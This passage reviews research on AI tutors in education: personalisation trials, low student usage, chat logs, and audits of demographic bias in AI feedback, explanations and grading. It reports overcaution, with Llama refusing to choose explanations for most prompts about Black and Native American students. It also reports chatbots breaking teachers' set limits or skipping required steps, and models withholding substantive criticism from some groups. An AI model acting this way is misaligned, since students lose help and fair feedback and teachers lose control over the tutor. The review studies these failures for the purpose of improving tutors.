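In the three 2026 experiments, personal information made no detectable difference when it changed only the tutor's wording. Eedi put it in the prompt, and Asher and colleagues put it in an explanation. In Taipei, Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions, another change to wording, and found no meaningful difference in exam scores or engagement. Scores rose when the software changed what the student had to do next, by setting a different problem or asking the student to correct the error one step at a time. Walkington's stories are a partial exception, because they changed the wording of the problem but not the task, though they may have made the task easier to understand.

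The profile may also matter less when the student's latest answer already contains most of what the tutor needs. On Eedi's platform, the wrong option a student picks points to a misconception, so a list of earlier misconceptions adds little. A failed Python program is harder to interpret. The student might have missed a bracket or might not understand loops, and evidence from several problems helps to show which. If this explanation is right, profiles should be most useful in subjects where a single answer reveals little, such as essay writing.

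Longer practice is the main alternative explanation for the successes. In Taipei and in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, the students who learned more had spent about twice as long on the task. If personalised problems make teenagers willing to practise longer in their own time, that is a benefit, and the Taipei students were volunteers on an optional course who had time to spare. In a school lesson the time is fixed. Eedi's students had one period a week, so time spent in conversation left less time for new questions, and their Star Maths scores showed no net gain. Chung and colleagues write that their method needed no extra instruction time, which is true for teachers, but the students spent more time learning.

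Engagement doesn't guarantee learning either. Adak and colleagues' survey of LLM tutoring cites a conversational tutor that held students' attention better than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

The studies also used different tests. The Taipei exam covered the course, and the 0.24 SD gain at Carnegie Mellon was on questions like those students had practised. Star Maths covers much more than students could practise in ten lessons. Older tutoring systems also produced larger gains on tests close to the practised material than on broad tests, so the Taipei algorithm might not have raised scores on a broad test any more than Eedi's tutors did.

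Alternatively, the Taipei program may simply have given everyone a better mix of problems. The fixed sequence ran from easy to hard, which is common practice, but nobody showed that it was the best fixed sequence. Researchers can test this with a yoked control, in which each comparison student gets the sequence that the program chose for another student. Both groups then see the same mix of difficulties, and only the fit to the individual differs. If the comparison students do as well, the developer can use one good sequence for the whole class and collect far less data.

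A learner profile can also help by informing a teacher's lessons. Eedi compared two other trials of its platform, one with a clear effect and one with a smaller effect that was not significant. In the successful trial, teachers used the platform's data in their lessons, for example by starting the next day with the homework question that most pupils had got wrong. In the other, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom. The comparison is weak evidence because teachers chose how to use the platform, but it suggests a use for learner data that trials of AI tutors seldom test.

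Most studies of LLM tutors can't answer these questions because they don't trace how the learner's profile affects learning. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching and 34 measured a later outcome for the learner or the task. Of the 20 that explicitly modelled the learner, 14 used the model to decide what the tutor did. Only 9 studies combined a learner model, tutor actions that depended on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome.

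## Records of how students use tutors in everyday settings

A tutor that raises scores in a trial will do little in a school where students seldom open it, so researchers also study records of ordinary use. The software logs each visit and answer. Chatbots also store the conversations, which researchers sort into categories such as requests for an answer or for an explanation. Researchers also survey students and teachers about their views.

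These records are good evidence of who uses a tutor, how they use it and what goes wrong, but poor evidence of whether it raises scores, because students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who don't. They also leave out some students. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) covers two runs of a programming course with 166 students, but analyses only the 71 who typed at least five prompts into the course's AI tool. The other 95 may have avoided AI or used ChatGPT in another window.

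### How little many students use a tutor

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested whether a human helper would get young children to use an AI reading tutor more. Their trials included 355 children in two American school districts. In District A, children in grades 1 to 5 used the tutor in after-school programmes, with programme staff as helpers. In District B, children in grades 1 to 3 used it at school, with middle school students as helpers. The researchers randomly assigned helpers to 120 children, and the rest worked alone. The helpers sat with two to five children at a time, encouraged them and sorted out technical problems, but did not teach reading.

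The schedule called for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, over 14 to 31 weeks. Nearly half of the children working alone never logged on. Including them, children working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in District A and 5.2 in District B. Over 22 weeks, the District A average adds up to about 48 minutes, compared with 22 scheduled hours. The tutor's provider says that children usually need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit.

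Sessions with a helper began with a ten-minute chat and ended with a short reflection, which left 15 minutes for the tutor instead of 30. Children with helpers still used the tutor more, by 1.0 minute a week in District A, which could be chance, and by 4.4 minutes in District B. They also read 71% and 80% more stories on it, though children working alone read only 0.28 and 1.14 stories a week. Reading scores did not improve. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trials can't show whether the tutor itself teaches reading. With so little use, any effect would also have been hard to detect.

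The averages combine sites with very different usage. At one District B school, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week, compared with 3 at the other, though the first figure comes from only 13 children. At one after-school site, helpers increased use by 5.5 minutes a week, while at two others the children with helpers used the tutor slightly less.

Among the children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. In Maryland, however, Liu and colleagues found that students with the lowest high school grades were generally the most likely to use the university's assistant. This may be because the college students went to the assistant when they wanted help, while the children had to keep up a routine of practice.

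Low use is an old problem in educational software. Only about 5% of students use a typical program as much as its makers recommend, which researchers call the five-percent problem. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) sets out the evidence. Researchers at Khan Academy had reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students in 99 school districts who used its exercises for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of the students did so. Studies of three similar programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, found gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD, again only for students who followed the recommendation.

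If Khan Academy raised the scores of that 4.7% by 0.26 SD and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain across all students would be 0.012 SD. The 0.26 SD is probably too high. Half an hour a week over a 36-week school year is 18 hours, which would produce a gain of 0.09 to 0.16 SD at the 0.005 to 0.009 SD per hour that Oreopoulos and Low cite for Khan Academy. Some regular users practised for longer, but others would probably have done well without it.

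Students also underuse conversational tutors. Khanmigo's users in Tennessee seldom turned to it when they made mistakes. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI tutor that listens to children read aloud. Children at risk of falling behind in reading who used Amira did better than similar children who did not, but only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk children (3%) used it for the recommended time.

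A Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Korbey (2025) reports that teachers feel pressure to cover more than two dozen standards a year, which leaves little time for practice.

The programs can also discourage students. Stacy Marple, a researcher quoted by Education Next, watched a seventh-grader click each answer in turn because she did not understand a question about isolating a variable, and the program could not explain the word "isolate". In another classroom, few students watched the help videos because the program counted a video as a hint and took points off. An AI tutor can explain a word on request, but the penalty for hints is harder to remove because classical knowledge tracing also treats a request for help as a wrong answer.

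### Goblins and its regular users

Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, seems to have done better at getting students to practise. Teachers assign the problems, and students can type, write on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. In the 2025–26 school year, a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered it to 6,000 middle schoolers. According to Barshay, half of them solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. These regular users scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardised test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this difference to about three extra months of learning.

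Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes the general method of comparing students who used a tool with similar students who did not. Researchers can match students on information in school records, such as last year's test score, but not on willingness to do homework, so the regular users might have made more progress than the others even with a textbook.

Teachers' choices could bias the result in either direction. The study's organisers encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, which would make the tutor look worse than it is. But some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it. Teachers who assign weekly practice and follow up on it may get better results with any program.

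The difference also seems a little too large. If each problem takes five minutes, 50 problems take about four hours, and four hours on Khan Academy would produce a gain of roughly 0.03 SD. Many regular users did more than the minimum, and Goblins may teach more per hour. However, only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, which is close to the usual five percent. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

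The company makes a much bolder claim. In *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, its chief executive, Sawyer Altman, writes that 55% of Goblins students reached growth of 0.26 SD, compared with 4.7% of Khan Academy's. The two percentages measure different things. The 4.7% is the share of Khan Academy students who used the program as recommended, and that group gained 0.26 SD more on average. The 55% is the share of Goblins students whose individual growth reached 0.26 SD, and Altman gives no figure for similar students without Goblins. If "growth" means ordinary improvement over a year, and students normally improve by about 0.25 SD, then nearly half of them would pass 0.26 SD with no tutor.

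The usage figures are more reliable than the test scores because they don't depend on a comparison group. Goblins reached some English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that the spoken conversation and the tutor's ability to speak Spanish and six other languages helped. Teachers' control over the assignments may have mattered too. In Sierra Leone, where take-up was also high, teachers ran the sessions in class.

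### Profiles built from a few answers

Low use also means that the learner profile rests on very little. Consider a student who does 50 problems in a year on a course with 25 skills, or two problems per skill. With the same knowledge-tracing parameters as in the first worked example, the tutor can end up with only four estimates for a skill:

| First answer | Second answer | Estimated probability of mastery |
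|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.93 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.59 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.17 |

None of them reaches the usual threshold of 0.95, so the tutor would never move this student on from any skill. The estimate also depends a good deal on the last answer, which may have been a slip. The classical model does not account for forgetting, so a skill rated secure in October is still rated secure in March, even if the student has not logged on since.

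Researchers call the difficulty of modelling a new student the cold-start problem. *Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports on three neural networks for knowledge tracing, trained on past students and tested on entirely new ones. All three did poorly at first and improved as the new students answered more questions. Zhang, Baker and Basu Mallick (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, repeated an earlier analysis with newer data and found that accuracy also varied with the type of problem, such as multiple choice or filling in a blank.

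Low use can also bias the model, because developers fit its parameters to logs in which regular users supply most of the answers. If those users learn faster, as the higher achievers in District A and District B might, the fitted learning rate will be too high for occasional users, and the tutor will overestimate their progress. Doroudi and Brunskill found the same problem in a simulation, where a model fitted to a mixed group overestimated the progress of slow learners.

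Developers can get more information from each answer by using the student's working as well as the result. *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025) describes a system that extracts signs of understanding from students' written solutions. Adding these signs generally improved predictions when the models had only a student's first five answers. Developers can also start from an outside test, as Khan Academy did with MAP scores in Tennessee. For a student who seldom logs on, though, the mistake they have just made may be the best information available.

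### What students ask for

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) used a language model to analyse 500 conversations between students and AI. In StudyChat, a collection of conversations that students on an AI course had with ChatGPT, 92.0% were mainly attempts to get answers and 2.0% were exploratory. On platforms that constrain the chatbot for teaching, the figures were 66.5% and 15.5%. During assessments, students' messages were 36% to 96% shorter than usual, and students shifted from exploring to extracting answers. A learner profile based on exam week would therefore be a poor guide to how a student behaves during the rest of the term.

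*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) reports much less answer-seeking. In the school classes it studied, teachers wrote the chatbot's instructions. Fewer than 1% of conversations went off track, and 15.1% included some answer-seeking. The teachers' instructions may have made a difference, but so did the counting method, because labelling a whole conversation as answer-seeking is different from noting that a student tried a shortcut at some point.

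Students' requests to an AI tutor don't always match their stated goals. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) compares the goals that 98 adolescents chose before a session with what they then typed. Only 11.8% said they just wanted the final solutions, and 69.7% wanted the AI to check their understanding. Yet on average just 16.3% of a student's requests asked for a check, and at least half of the students never asked for one. The request figures are provisional because a language model coded the requests and the researchers are still checking its coding by hand. A tutor that relied on stated goals would have overestimated how often students would ask for checks, but it could act on those goals by offering checks itself.

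Links between what students type and their grades may not be causal. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of StudyChat in which students who got more explanations from the AI had higher average grades, and students who pasted in more of the assignment had lower ones. Pasting may harm learning, or students who are already lost may paste more. In a broader model from the same reanalysis, nothing significantly predicted grades. Language models can also be unreliable at coding subtle behaviour, so each use should be checked against human coders.

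### How chatbots depart from teachers' instructions

Transcripts are best at showing what the tutor does wrong. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that university teachers had built on Playlab, a non-profit website. The teachers were taking a course on AI in education and set up each chatbot by writing instructions in plain English. The researchers had those instructions, so they could compare each chatbot's behaviour with what its teacher had asked for.

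Researchers analysed 900 conversations that real users, mostly students, had with 35 chatbots in active use. They listed 29 kinds of failure, from incorrect facts to ignoring a student's question. Two researchers coded 45 conversations by hand and agreed on the right labels, and a language model then coded the rest. The model's agreement with the researchers on those 45 was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but a failure that occurs in 9% of conversations would appear in only about four of the 45, so the check is weak for rarer failures.

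The chatbot's most common failure was skipping a step that the teacher required, such as asking students to propose a thesis before giving them feedback on an essay. This happened in 53.8% of conversations. The chatbot overloaded the student with information or several questions at once in 37.1% of conversations, never explained its role in 33.4%, broke a limit set by the teacher in 16.6%, and gave wrong content in 10.1%.

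Five of the 35 chatbots account for 56.4% of the conversations, so these popular chatbots strongly influence the totals. The chatbot gave the answer away too early in 8.6% of conversations, or about 77 cases, and roughly 60 of those came from a single chatbot. Others kept guiding students who needed no more help. Telling every chatbot to give more help, or less, would therefore improve some and make others worse.

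Liu, Xiao and colleagues then built a fix, which leaves the teacher's instructions unchanged. Before any conversation starts, the language model extracts from those instructions a list of what the student has to do. The chatbot introduces itself, and for every reply the software adds the list and six short prompts, each aimed at one common failure. The researchers recruited 200 American college students online and randomly assigned them to ten of the chatbots, with or without the fix. The percentages of conversations with each failure, giving the ten chatbots equal weight, were:

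| Failure | Original chatbot | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| Too much information | 39.7 | 7.6 |
| Several questions at once | 27.7 | 1.1 |
| Broke a limit set by the teacher | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Wrong content | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Did not explain its role | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Gave the answer too early (not a target) | 6.0 | 9.8 |

The average number of targeted failures per conversation fell 65.2%, from 1.41 to 0.49. Nearly two thirds of the drop came from the two kinds of overload, which are easy to fix by asking for shorter replies and one question at a time. The most common failure, skipping steps, fell by only about a quarter. The chatbots also became somewhat more likely to give away answers too early, a worrying side effect given the Turkish trial.

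The participants played the part of a student for a few minutes, with no coursework of their own at stake, and nobody tested what they learned. The same language model coded the original conversations and judged whether the fix worked.

The students opened these chatbots through anonymous links, so the chatbots had no stored profile of them. In 57.1% of the cases where a chatbot gave the answer too early, it had not first checked what the student already knew. A learner profile would supply some of that information, but it would also add instructions to a prompt that the model already follows imperfectly. This may be one reason adding students' history made so little difference in Eedi's 2026 trial.

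### What students and teachers report

Surveys can reveal dissatisfaction that usage logs don't show. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that students on a cybersecurity course sent an AI tutor 142,526 queries, most often to check or fix their own work. When asked for their opinions, about half of the students judged the tutor useful, and a majority rated it below human teaching assistants on every measure. Over the semester, 57.3% stopped using it or used it less. Survey samples are often small, however. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that all 165 students in Eedi's 2025 trial were invited to fill in a survey, and 27 replied.

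Trust depends partly on who students think they are talking to. In an experiment in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students believed they had a human tutor in one session and an AI tutor in the other, but the same person wrote the feedback in both. Thinking the tutor was human could make students feel connected and work harder, but it could also make them afraid to make mistakes or ask too many questions. Students who feel freer to make mistakes with an AI may give it a more accurate picture of what they don't understand.

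*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites surveys in which about half of students say that AI chatbots improve their learning. A small study at the University of Massachusetts illustrates why such reports are weak evidence. *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, by Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, compared two sections of an economics course with the same lectures and exams. The 29 students in one section could use AI and were trained to do so, while the 28 in the other could not and got study advice without AI. The AI section was more engaged in class and, according to UMass Amherst, more confident, but its scores on supervised exams were no different.

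With so few students, a difference of less than about 0.5 SD would have been hard to tell from chance, so AI may have helped or harmed learning moderately. The result still fits the Turkish trial, in which students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 learned less without realising it. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were also more likely than their classmates to report asking their instructors fewer questions. If they felt they needed less help, their exam results would be better evidence of whether they did than their own opinion.

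Jacobson reports that 84% of Americans surveyed by the Century Foundation, a left-leaning US think tank, were worried about technology companies profiting from students' personal data. In the same survey, 81% were concerned that teachers are under pressure to use AI without proof that it helps students learn.

Parents in New Mexico have objected to Amira's recordings of their children's voices. The state requires schools to test young children's reading three times a year with Amira, and parents wanted to know how long the company keeps the recordings and what it does with them. Amira says it does not use them commercially. The state now allows districts to use a different test. The school district in Las Cruces has turned off the recording feature and told parents that it will stop using Amira as a tutor.

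## Audits that change the student's profile and compare the tutor's response

A profile audit keeps the student's work the same and changes only the description of the student, so any consistent difference in the tutor's replies must come from the description. Transcripts don't show what the tutor would have written to the same student under a different profile, and comparing two students' transcripts doesn't help much, because the students also did different work.

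Audits can catch models that treat students differently because of their race, as well as models that ignore a student's record of mistakes. Most audits test general-purpose models rather than the products schools buy, partly because companies rarely publish the prompts behind their tutors.

### One essay, thirteen prompts

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), from Stanford University, is the most detailed audit of writing feedback. The researchers drew 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from a public collection. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama) to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages in each essay. The prompt either did not describe the student or added one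 sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation". Twelve such sentences covered race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disability and learning English as a new language. Including the prompt with no description, each model produced 13 sets of feedback on each essay, for a total of 31,200.

To find out what changed, the researchers compared how often each word appeared under two descriptions. Suppose the models write 100,000 words about essays labelled Black and 100,000 about the same essays labelled white, and "evidence" appears 200 times in the first set and 300 times in the second. It is 1.5 times as common in the second. A rare word that appears twice and three times has the same ratio, but that could easily be luck. The method therefore takes the logarithm of the ratio and divides it by its margin of uncertainty,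 which gives a score of about 4.4 for "evidence" and 0.4 for the rare word. Only scores above 1.96 count as significant. The researchers then dropped words tied to the essay topics, kept those that differed in more than one model, and listed the top 20 for each description. Some of them were:

| Description of the student | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
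| Black (compared with white) | powerful, great, experience, our | evidence, claim, specific, unclear |
| Hispanic (compared with white) | English, formal, vocabulary, family | evidence, argument, reasoning, claim |
| Female (compared with male) | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, support, detail, data |
| English learner (compared with no description) | language, spelling, verb, correct | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
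| Learning disability (compared with no description) | shorter, simpler, easier, let's | reasoning, analysis, argument, vague |
| Low achievement (compared with high) | spelling, error, correct, unclear | compelling, nuanced, strengthen, potential |
| Unmotivated (compared with motivated) | let's, great, love, interesting | nuanced, strengthen, structure, clarity |

One comment for a student labelled Black began "Your personal story is powerful!" A student labelled female got "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" GPT-4o advised a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled white were more often told to support a claim with specific evidence from the article.

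Tan and colleagues found that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less substantive criticism for the same work, a pattern called feedback withholding bias. Students labelled as English learners or low achievers received plenty of criticism, but comments on spelling and grammar replaced comments on the argument.

The researchers also measured what share of the feedback came from each 20-word list, ignoring very common words and words about the topic. With no description of the student, 1.0% came from the "Black" list, and labelling the student "Black" raised that share by 1.9 percentage points. The "unmotivated" label raised the share from its list by 4.3 points, from 5.8%, but the "female" label raised the share from its list by only 0.6 points, from 6.1%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen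 words whose frequency differed in this same feedback. More surprisingly, the "white" label also raised the share from the "Black" list, by 0.35 points. Mentioning any race seems to bring in some language about identity.

The effects of race and gender also depended on the essay topic. The word lists from the two topics, analysed separately, overlapped by 63–72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation, but by only 24–38% for race and gender. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, so the general pattern is more reliable than any particular word in the table.

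A teacher is unlikely to type a student's race into a prompt, but a name may suggest it. In a further test, the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Feedback for Black names used somewhat more words from the "Black" list, and feedback for non-white or non-male names used slightly more from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists. These effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. They are still useful evidence because the researchers had not used this feedback to choose the words on the lists. Labels can also reach a model without a teacher typing them if a school connects a tutor to its student records.

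Word counts can't show that any one comment was bad, and nobody graded the feedback for quality. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review AI feedback before students see it, which would slow the feedback down. But a teacher reading one student's feedback at a time would probably miss the bias, because it appears only across hundreds of essays.

### The same habit in human teachers

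Psychologists described feedback withholding bias in people before anyone looked for it in language models. In 2012 Alyssa Croft and Toni Schmader reported that evaluators who worried about appearing racist gave minority students less criticism. Kent Harber and colleagues found a related bias in American public schools, where teachers overpraised minority students' work. Tan thinks the models learned the pattern from human writing. That is plausible, but the audit can't test it because it changed the prompts, not the training data.

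Human teachers are not always lenient. In an experiment by Quinn (2022), teachers were less likely to rate writing as at or above grade level when they thought the child who wrote it was Black rather than white. When they used a rubric with specific criteria, the ratings were essentially the same. *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias* found no difference in the feedback that examiners gave Asian and white students in undergraduate clinical exams. Both groups got the same balance of positive and negative comments, and the examiners concentrated on what each student had done badly.

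Clear criteria may therefore reduce bias in people. The Stanford audit's prompts contained no rubric, so its results can't show whether one would also reduce bias in a model. Adding a rubric to the same prompts would be an easy way to test this.

### How hard an explanation, and how high a grade

An earlier audit, *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024), tested whether models choose easier material for some students. It covered nine models, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and 27 student labels such as "low-income", "female" and "physically disabled". In one task, the model chose among explanations of the same subject at three or five levels of difficulty. In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers used word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to read it.

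The labels for income and disability made the biggest differences, and those for race and sex the smallest. The bias didn't always follow stereotypes. GPT-4o chose easier news articles for female students than for male students, but harder articles for disabled students than for others. When it wrote its own explanations, it made them simpler for disabled students. In an explanation of exchange rates, a low-income student read about swapping apples for oranges, and a high-income student read about international business. Llama refused to choose an explanation for more than 90% of the prompts about Black and Native American students, and for fewer than 20% of the others. These refusals may be meant to avoid bias, but they leave the students without help.

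The audit's bias scores don't show how large these differences were, because they divide each difference by the spread among the labels. Average grade levels of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for three groups produce the same scores as 8, 10 and 12. The prompts also encouraged guessing, because they asked for an explanation suited to the student's "experience and prior knowledge" but supplied only a label. Weissburg and colleagues compare this to a tutor's first meeting with a student, before the tutor has seen any of the student's answers.

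*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, reports the differences in grade levels. It used 100 Indian and 100 American student profiles that combined income, disability, type of college and other traits. Four models, including GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS 20B, explained mathematics and science problems to each student. Income affected every model's replies. GPT-4o-mini, for example, wrote at an average grade level of 11.2 for high-income American students and 10.6 for low-income ones. Race and caste alone mostly made no significant difference. When disadvantages were combined, the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

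The clearest sign of stereotyping came from profiles of students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit students through a very competitive exam in mathematics and science. Adding a disability to these profiles lowered the grade level of the explanations from 11.4 to 10.7, although passing the exam is much better evidence of what a student can understand. But GPT-OSS 20B wrote more complex explanations for disabled students than for others, so a school can't assume that one model's bias will appear in another.

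Readability formulas are a crude measure of teaching because they give a clear explanation in short sentences a lower grade level than a muddled one in long sentences. In one published pair of replies, the explanation of a circuit was at grade level 18.7 for a privileged student and 8.4 for a disadvantaged one. Both replies wrongly subtracted voltages directly, which doesn't generally work in an alternating-current circuit. The simpler reply also used much of its limited length on basic definitions, a loss that matters more than its low readability score.

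Bias in grading can depend on how the prompt reveals the student's background. Melissa Warr of New Mexico State University and her colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 the same passage of student writing with different descriptions of its author. According to NMSU, naming the student's race produced no clear bias, but ChatGPT gave lower scores to a student from an "inner-city public school" than to one from an "elite private school". *Racist or just biased?* (2024), on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a similar test in which the researchers changed only whether the student liked rap or classical music. Both the scores and the reading level of the feedback changed. The researchers concluded that the AI was racist, but warned that their conclusion might partly reflect their own confirmation bias.

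Bias can appear even when models grade arithmetic. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, had eight models grade two versions of a mathematics assignment 30 times each. In one version a mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, and in the other she buys rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. Four of the six answers were right in both, so each deserved 67%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the Whole Foods version 10 points more and GPT-4 Turbo gave it 2 more. The other six models showed no significant gap, but several of them gave full marks despite the wrong answers, which would hide any bias. Grading the same two versions repeatedly also reveals little about how the models would grade other students' work.

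### Newer models

All four models in the Stanford audit were at least a generation old when the paper appeared in April 2026, and Warr's results are even older. An audit of one model may not apply to its successor. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and even the direction of the bias changed between versions of a model.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five tutors, including a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Each tutor discussed mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with a simulated student, played by a small Llama model. The simulated student stayed the same, but the tutor's prompt described the student as a girl or a boy, an immigrant or native-born, a native English speaker or not, or from a low-, middle- or high-income family. Another model judged whether each reply identified the student's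 mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested a concrete next step and used a suitable tone. Its judgements agreed well with those of three researchers.

Each comparison was scored from 0, meaning neither description consistently got better results, to 1, meaning one description always did. A gap of 0.10, roughly a 55–45 split among the questions on which the help differed, counted as large enough to matter. The three largest gaps were all in physics. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.28 (roughly a 64–36 split) when the label concerned the student's first language and 0.22 when it concerned immigration. For GPT-5-mini, the first-language gap was 0.21 (roughly 60–40). Gaps for gender and income were smaller. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the smallest gaps with explicit labels, but not when the prompt contained only a name.

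The smaller gaps may be noise. GPT-5-mini tutored on only 150 physics questions, and with that few, even a fair tutor would show an average gap of about 0.08 by chance, or more if its help was often identical. The averages also show only how uneven the help was, not which group did better.

Zhao and colleagues also tested incorrect profiles by having the simulated student state one gender while the tutor's prompt gave the other. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger than when the two agreed. For GPT-5-mini in physics, it rose from 0.17 to 0.29. A school record that lists the wrong gender could cause the same contradiction.

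Training a model to teach doesn't necessarily make it fairer. One of the five tutors, a version of the model Qwen2.5 trained further for tutoring, was more consistent than the original in the tone of its corrections but less consistent in identifying mistakes in mathematics and physics. Zhao and colleagues cite *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that bias also affects commercial tutors already in use.

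### When a tutor ignores what it should use

A tutor that gave every student the same reply would pass all these tests for bias without personalising anything. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether models use the information a good tutor needs. They took 75 short episodes from Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for algebra, in which children solved equations with a parent's help. Three models, the newest being GPT-4o, suggested what the parent might say. The full prompt included the child's correct steps, wrong steps and hints, the skills involved, and the next step. The researchers removed these one at a time and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed.

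Removing information significantly changed a model's suggestions in only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information. The exception was Llama 3 70B, when the researchers removed the child's mistakes. With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

The test was probably too strict, though. It compared the difference between replies with and without some information to the difference between randomly shuffled pairs of replies, most of which came from different episodes. Removing a child's mistakes therefore had to change a suggestion about as much as switching to another algebra problem would. A small but important change, such as advice to add 2 instead of dividing by 4, would not register. The results show that the models did not adapt dramatically, but they may have adapted in smaller ways that the test missed.

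*Learning Context Matters* (Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and more detailed profiles. The researchers created 50 imaginary calculus students, using published averages and correlations from a well-known questionnaire about motivation and study habits to make the combinations of traits realistic. One student, for example, believed that effort would pay off but often felt uneasy in exams and gave up on dull material. GPT-5.2 chose the five most important of 22 teaching strategies for each student, and repeated the choice 100 times. The researchers compared its choices with those of two experienced calculus instructors.

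Without a profile, GPT-5.2 relied heavily on worked examples and guided practice. When given a profile, it more often used strategies such as setting goals and monitoring progress. Its plans also moved closer to the instructors' for all 50 students, and the distance shrank by at least 10% for more than half of them. But the plans still focused much less on the individual learner than the instructors' did.

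The researchers wrote a profile with 15 traits from the questionnaire and 8 irrelevant ones, such as having two siblings. They then removed each trait in turn and measured how much the plan changed. Most of the irrelevant traits had little effect, but a liking for crossword puzzles and a preference for physical books changed the plans noticeably. Some traits that the instructors considered important, including critical thinking and the habit of rehearsing material, had little effect. The researchers found no significant relationship between how relevant the instructors thought a trait was and how much it influenced GPT-5.2, but with only 23 traits, they could have missed a moderate relationship.

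The instructors' judgments are also an uncertain standard. For a given trait, they agreed on an average of 2.13 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 if they had chosen at random from the list. They agreed only moderately on which traits were relevant. The "expert" plan is the average of two people who disagreed on more than half their choices, so another good instructor's plan might also have differed from it. The study also does not show that following the experts' plan would help students learn more. It does suggest that a model may give weight to the wrong parts of a profile, which could be one reason why adding students' history to the prompt made no detectable difference in Eedi's 2026 trial.

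### Accommodation or stereotype

Some of the differences that audits find may be good teaching. A student with dyslexia may want shorter paragraphs, and a student who arrived in the country last year may need simpler English. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that research on AI fairness focuses too much on treating all groups the same, and that ignoring real differences can also be unfair. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that models do poorly on tests where the right answer depends on recognising such differences, possibly because treating everyone the same is easier. Many teachers also believe that students become more engaged when teachers acknowledge their culture. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to a student's background may be better than ignoring it, if the company explains what its tutor does and why.

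The Stanford audit is also limited here because it gave every essay every label, so many of the labels were false. Feedback that was wrong for a native speaker's essay might have suited a real English learner. But a real learner's difficulties with English would normally be visible in the essay, and the model could comment on them without a label. If the essay has few language errors, the label gives the model a reason to look for problems that aren't there.

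The most important distinction is between a tutor changing how it explains something and changing what it expects of the student. Suppose an essay has weak evidence and several spelling mistakes. Explaining both problems in plain English would accommodate a student who is learning the language. Correcting the spelling without mentioning the evidence would lower the standard, and the models' comments shifted in that direction. To check for this directly, teachers could list the main problems in each essay without knowing who wrote it, and researchers could count how many of them appear in the feedback under each label.

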